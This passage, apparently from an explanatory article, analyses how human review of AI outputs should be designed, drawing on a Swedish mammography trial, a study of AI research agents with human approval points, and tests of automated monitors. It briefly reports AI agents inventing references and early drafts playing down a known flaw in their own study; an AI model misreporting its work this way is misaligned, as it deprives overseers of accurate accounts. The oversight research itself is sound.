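Two other experiments are consistent with the idea that forcing works when people can check the answer. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced over-reliance when people corrected spelling and grammar or looked for the shortest path through a network, where anyone can check a path's length by adding it up. Romeo and Conti similarly recommend designs that encourage people to verify the AI's advice independently. The existing experiments differ in too many other ways to test the idea directly, so a direct test would need to vary only whether reviewers could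 check the answer.

### Sending people only the doubtful cases

Selective review saves effort by sending people only the cases most likely to need them. It can also improve accuracy, even if the reviewers get no better.

Take the reviewer from the first worked example, who catches 40% of errors and wrongly changes 3% of correct outputs, and an AI that is 95% accurate. Suppose that the fifth of cases where the AI is least confident contains 60% of its errors:

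| Out of 10,000 cases | AI errors | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Net effect of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 least confident | 300 | 120 | 51 | 69 fewer errors |
| 8,000 others | 200 | 80 | 234 | 154 more errors |
| All 10,000 | 500 | 200 | 285 | 85 more errors |

This reviewer introduces more errors than they fix when the AI is more than about 93% accurate. The AI is 85% accurate on the doubtful fifth of cases and 97.5% accurate on the others, so reviewing only the doubtful cases reduces errors and takes a fifth of the time needed to review everything, which would increase errors overall.

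The benefit depends on how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score did no better than chance, the 2,000 cases would contain only 100 errors, and the reviewer would correct 40 and introduce 57. Chatrath and colleagues found that the confidence of two leading models was only modestly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Doubtful cases may also be hard for people, which would lower the catch rate, although more frequent errors should help reviewers stay alert. Selective review leaves the 200 errors in the other cases uncorrected, so an organisation needs another way to find them, such as checking a random sample.

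### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best real-world test of this approach is MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard procedure or to screening in which AI helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the process:

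1. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 7% of scans scored 10.
3. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but the software initially hid its marks on suspicious areas. Their instructions were to turn the marks on only at the end of their reading.
4. The software flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of scans as "extra-high risk". Radiologists were supposed to recall these women for more tests unless the AI's finding was an obvious false alarm.
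5. Radiologists made the final decision and could take difficult cases to a meeting of two colleagues.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The table combines them with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues.

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
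| Detection rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported process found significantly more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got the all-clear. The trial did not time the readings, so reading time could have fallen by more or less than 44%.

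Interval cancers, which are found between screenings, matter because they include cancers that radiologists missed. They were 12% less common with AI, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did so.

The detection rate is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. It rose mostly because screening found more cancers: the AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light otherwise within the two-year follow-up. Finding them sooner helps women whose cancers would have become dangerous, but leads to needless treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm. The number of low-grade cancers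 confined to the milk ducts did not rise, which is reassuring, but the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100.

### Why changing the whole process may beat a final check

The Swedish arrangement had a person read scans after the AI. It also dropped the second reader for more than nine in ten scans, keeping one only for those most likely to show cancer.

The risk score also showed radiologists when to be suspicious, which a general instruction to be careful can't do. A high score can make a radiologist more willing to recall a woman, and a low score can make them less willing. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias" and say they introduced it deliberately. The bias could lead radiologists to miss a cancer with a low score, but there are few such cancers if the scores are accurate.

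The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women whose scans the AI had flagged as extra-high risk. Recalling all of them would probably have added several hundred false alarms. But whether the radiologists were right to dismiss so many flags depends on how many of the women they didn't recall later developed cancer.

A person who only checks finished outputs has fewer advantages, because they see every case, including thousands where a change is more likely to do harm than good, and often have no information beyond what the AI used. Hernström and colleagues compare their 29% increase in detected cancers with increases of only 4% to 5% in two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, which compared one radiologist using AI with two radiologists. Those studies used different software, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the new process caused the larger increase.

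MASAI tested the risk scores, hidden marks and second readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* also notes that the trial used one AI system and moderately to highly experienced radiologists in one country. A clinic with less experienced staff might get different results from the same software.

### Research agents with three human decisions

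A second redesign put people at three points in the work of AI research agents. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), agents carried out social-science studies from choosing a question to drafting the paper. The studies used data on health, ageing and the population of Qing-dynasty China.

In half of the 200 main runs, the agents wrote their own code for preparing and analysing the data and moved between stages without approval. The other half used the same language model, but fixed, pre-written procedures handled the data and statistics, and a researcher had to approve the question, the method for separating cause from coincidence, and publication. The researcher made the first two decisions before seeing the final results, so an exciting finding could not make a weak method look better.

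Three experts then judged the outputs and found a critical failure, such as an invented reference or a conclusion the data did not support, in 72% of runs without the changes and 16% with them. The failure rate fell most with the Qing-dynasty data, from 88% to 16%. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because the model had the least knowledge of that dataset.

One run shows how the changes can work together. The agents were estimating how a Chinese rural health-insurance scheme had affected inflammation by comparing rural with urban residents. A fixed statistical test showed that the two groups' trends already differed before the scheme began, so the comparison was unsound. Early AI drafts played this down, but later rounds of review treated it as a serious defect, and the researcher refused to approve the paper. The test had already produced the evidence, so the researcher did not have to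 find the problem in a finished paper.

### How much did the people contribute?

To separate the two changes, Zhu and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. Each cell in this table covers 20 runs:

| Runs with a critical failure | With human decisions | Without human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| With fixed data procedures | 4 (20%) | 7 (35%) |
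| Without fixed data procedures | 9 (45%) | 14 (70%) |

Together, the changes cut failures by 50 percentage points. Human decisions account for 15 of those points if they are added after the fixed procedures, or 25 if they are added first, and the fixed procedures account for the rest. So people contributed between 30% and 50% of the improvement in this small sample.

It is uncertain whether adding the human decisions reduced failures. With fixed procedures in place, there were only three fewer failures in 20 runs. When the runs with and without fixed procedures are combined, failures fell from 21 in 40 to 13 in 40, a difference that a rough test can't distinguish from chance. The effect of the fixed procedures is clearer, with failures falling from 23 in 40 to 11 in 40. This is slightly puzzling, because the experts classified only one failure in each half of the main experiment as mainly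 a data-processing error. The procedures may have helped indirectly, for example by giving the agents reliable results to describe.

The scoring also favours the human decisions, because a run counted as a success if the researcher refused to publish a flawed study. That is reasonable for measuring harm, since the flaw went no further, but a researcher who refused everything would have had a failure rate of zero. In the main experiment, 35% of the runs with both changes lacked a credible method, but only 16% counted as failures, presumably because the researcher stopped many of the others. The changes raised the share of runs with a credible method from 31% to 65%, which is a large improvement but smaller than the headline figures suggest.

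Zhu and colleagues did not measure how often the researcher wrongly rejected a sound study, or how long the decisions took. A run took 20 to 25 minutes of computing, so ten minutes on each decision would more than double the run's length.

### Warnings, confidence figures and automated checks

Telling reviewers how likely the AI is to be wrong takes almost no time, but the results depend on how the message is worded and how accurate it is. In the meal experiment, the group that saw the AI's confidence whenever the AI was unsure did no better than the group that saw only an explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrase. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, told participants in a medical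 experiment how often an AI was wrong. Stating this as a risk of error worked better than stating the equivalent accuracy.

A general warning, like an instruction to be more suspicious, will probably lead reviewers to catch more of the AI's errors but also to override more of its correct answers. A warning on a particular case is more useful, if the AI is wrong more often in cases like it.

Automated checks can supply those warnings or block an error outright. They suit questions with a definite answer, such as whether a citation exists. They don't get tired, and Anthropic's automated check stopped far more of the planted dangerous commands than its human testers did. But a check can perform worse in use than in development. The software that spotted manipulation in *AI Watchdog* matched the scripted labels 92% of the time on the messages used to choose it, but only about 80% during the experiment.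 An organisation should also count a check's false alarms, because reviewers learn to ignore a check that raises too many.

### Better reviewers and second readers

Choosing skilled reviewers can both catch more AI errors and reduce wrong overrides. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice the share of wrong suggestions that the inexperienced ones did, and changed slightly fewer of the right ones. At the measured rates, review by the very experienced group raises accuracy if the AI is less than 72% accurate, while review by the inexperienced group does so only if the AI is less than 49% accurate. But experts are scarce, and an organisation needs many cases with known answers to identify them, because some less skilled reviewers will do well on a short test by luck.

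Practice with known AI errors might make existing reviewers more skilled, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Sossavi and colleagues studied radiologists who had read a summary of their AI's typical failures. They were much better at correcting one common kind of false alarm than other kinds. Training should also include correct outputs, so that reviewers learn when to leave the AI's answer alone. Seeded-error tests can also serve as practice if reviewers get the answers afterwards.

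The MASAI trial provides another hint that people learn from feedback. Sánchez reports that, among the first 80,000 women, screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a gain of about 20%. By the end of the trial, the gain was 29%. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned to use the AI, partly by seeing the test results of women they had recalled. Judging from these figures, however, detection without AI fell to about 4.5 per 1,000 among the later women, so chance may explain part of the widening gap.

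A second reviewer helps if the two people work independently and make different mistakes. In Danish screening data from *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone detected 63.7% of cancers, while two readers with a procedure for settling disagreements detected 73.9%, with no increase in false alarms. If both readers had been equally good and their misses unrelated, at least one of them would have noticed about 87%. The actual figure is lower, probably because both readers miss the same difficult cancers and because some correct suspicions are dismissed when they disagree. The gain of ten percentage points is valuable in cancer screening, but adding a second reader roughly doubles the reading time.

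An AI can also act as the independent reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier study in which two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Scans with a high AI score went to a joint meeting even if neither radiologist had marked them. This process did better than conventional reading. It prevents the AI from influencing the radiologists' initial readings but adds meetings, whereas the MASAI process reduced the number of readings.

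Rotating reviewers between tasks should help when attention fades. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands late in long sessions, which suggests that reviewers would catch more in shorter sessions. Rotation is easy to try where cases are short and unrelated, but it is a poor choice when each new reviewer needs an hour to understand a software project.

### Keeping skills that the AI now exercises

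People who only review an AI's work may become worse at doing that work themselves, and therefore worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Bainbridge made this argument about plant operators in 1983. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* applies it to office work, using the example of a lawyer who reviews AI-drafted contracts for two years and may eventually stop noticing when a clause is missing. It recommends that reviewers regularly do the work without the AI, as pilots practice flying without autopilot.

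The article doesn't measure reviewers' skills over time, so it doesn't establish how fast they decline. But even a moderate decline could make useful review harmful. If the catch rate of the reviewer in the first worked example fell from 40% to 25%, while the wrong-override rate stayed at 3%, review would stop raising accuracy once the AI was more than 89% accurate, instead of 93%. The AI may also be improving, in which case it would reach that threshold sooner.

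The MASAI trial can't show whether radiologists would keep performing as well if they used AI for every scan. Before each reading session, its radiologists rolled a die to decide whether to read scans from the AI group or the standard group, so they did about half of their trial sessions without AI. This gave them the practice that the World Economic Forum article recommends. Radiologists who always used AI wouldn't get that practice, and might not keep performing as well as those in the trial.

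Sessions without AI are easier to justify if they also produce useful data. A hospital could have each radiologist read a random sample of scans without AI, then compare their answers with the AI's and with the patients' later diagnoses. The hospital would learn whether radiologists' skills were declining and find some of the AI's confident errors. Doctors should still consult the AI's reading of these scans before making a final decision.

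### When to remove review

Sometimes the best change is to stop reviewing. Let *M* be the harm avoided by correcting an error, *O* the harm done by a wrong override, and *T* the cost of reviewing one case. Review is worthwhile if:

(1 − *a*)*cM* > *awO* + *T*

Suppose the reviewer in the selective-review example costs $4 per case, or four minutes at $60 an hour. This table gives the net benefit for 10,000 cases:

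| | Every error costs $1,000 | Missed errors cost $2,000 and wrong overrides $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Review all cases | Loss of $125,000 | Gain of $75,000 |
| Review the doubtful fifth | Gain of $61,000 | Gain of $181,000 |

If all errors are equally serious, reviewing only the doubtful fifth of cases works better than having no review, which in turn works better than reviewing everything. An organisation should therefore apply the test separately to each type of case. Zhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a theoretical model of AI research, where a human decision point is worthwhile at some stages but not at others. It is least worthwhile where the AI produces few alternatives to choose between and general supervision of the whole process does more good per hour.

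Some mammograms may soon no longer need a human reader. AuntMinnie reports that in a Swedish study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists. Radiologists would still examine the women the AI recalled, so its false alarms would lead to more tests but not directly to treatment. Nobody would recheck the women it cleared, so missed cancers are the main risk.

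Whether that trade is good also depends on how the AI's errors compare with people's. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with the reader's 5.5%. That is about 1.8 more cancers and eight more false alarms per 1,000 women, or between four and five false alarms for each extra cancer. A screening programme might well accept that ratio, but a bank deciding whether to freeze customers' accounts might not.

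The estimates of *c* and *w* are often too uncertain to justify removing review all at once. An organisation could instead skip review for a random sample of low-risk cases and compare the outcomes with those of similar cases that people reviewed. If the results are no worse, it can skip review for more cases. Such a trial is safe only where the organisation can find and reverse errors before they do serious harm, which rules out many medical and police decisions. Where the law requires a person to take part, the organisation can improve the review but can't remove it.

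Someone also has to track the system's performance across many cases after case-by-case review ends, and retrain or redesign the system when performance declines. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight. Stopping routine review removes one source of information about errors, so part of the time saved should go to checking random samples and hearing appeals. If the AI's accuracy then falls below the break-even point, the organisation can bring review back, as long as it still employs people who know how to do the work.
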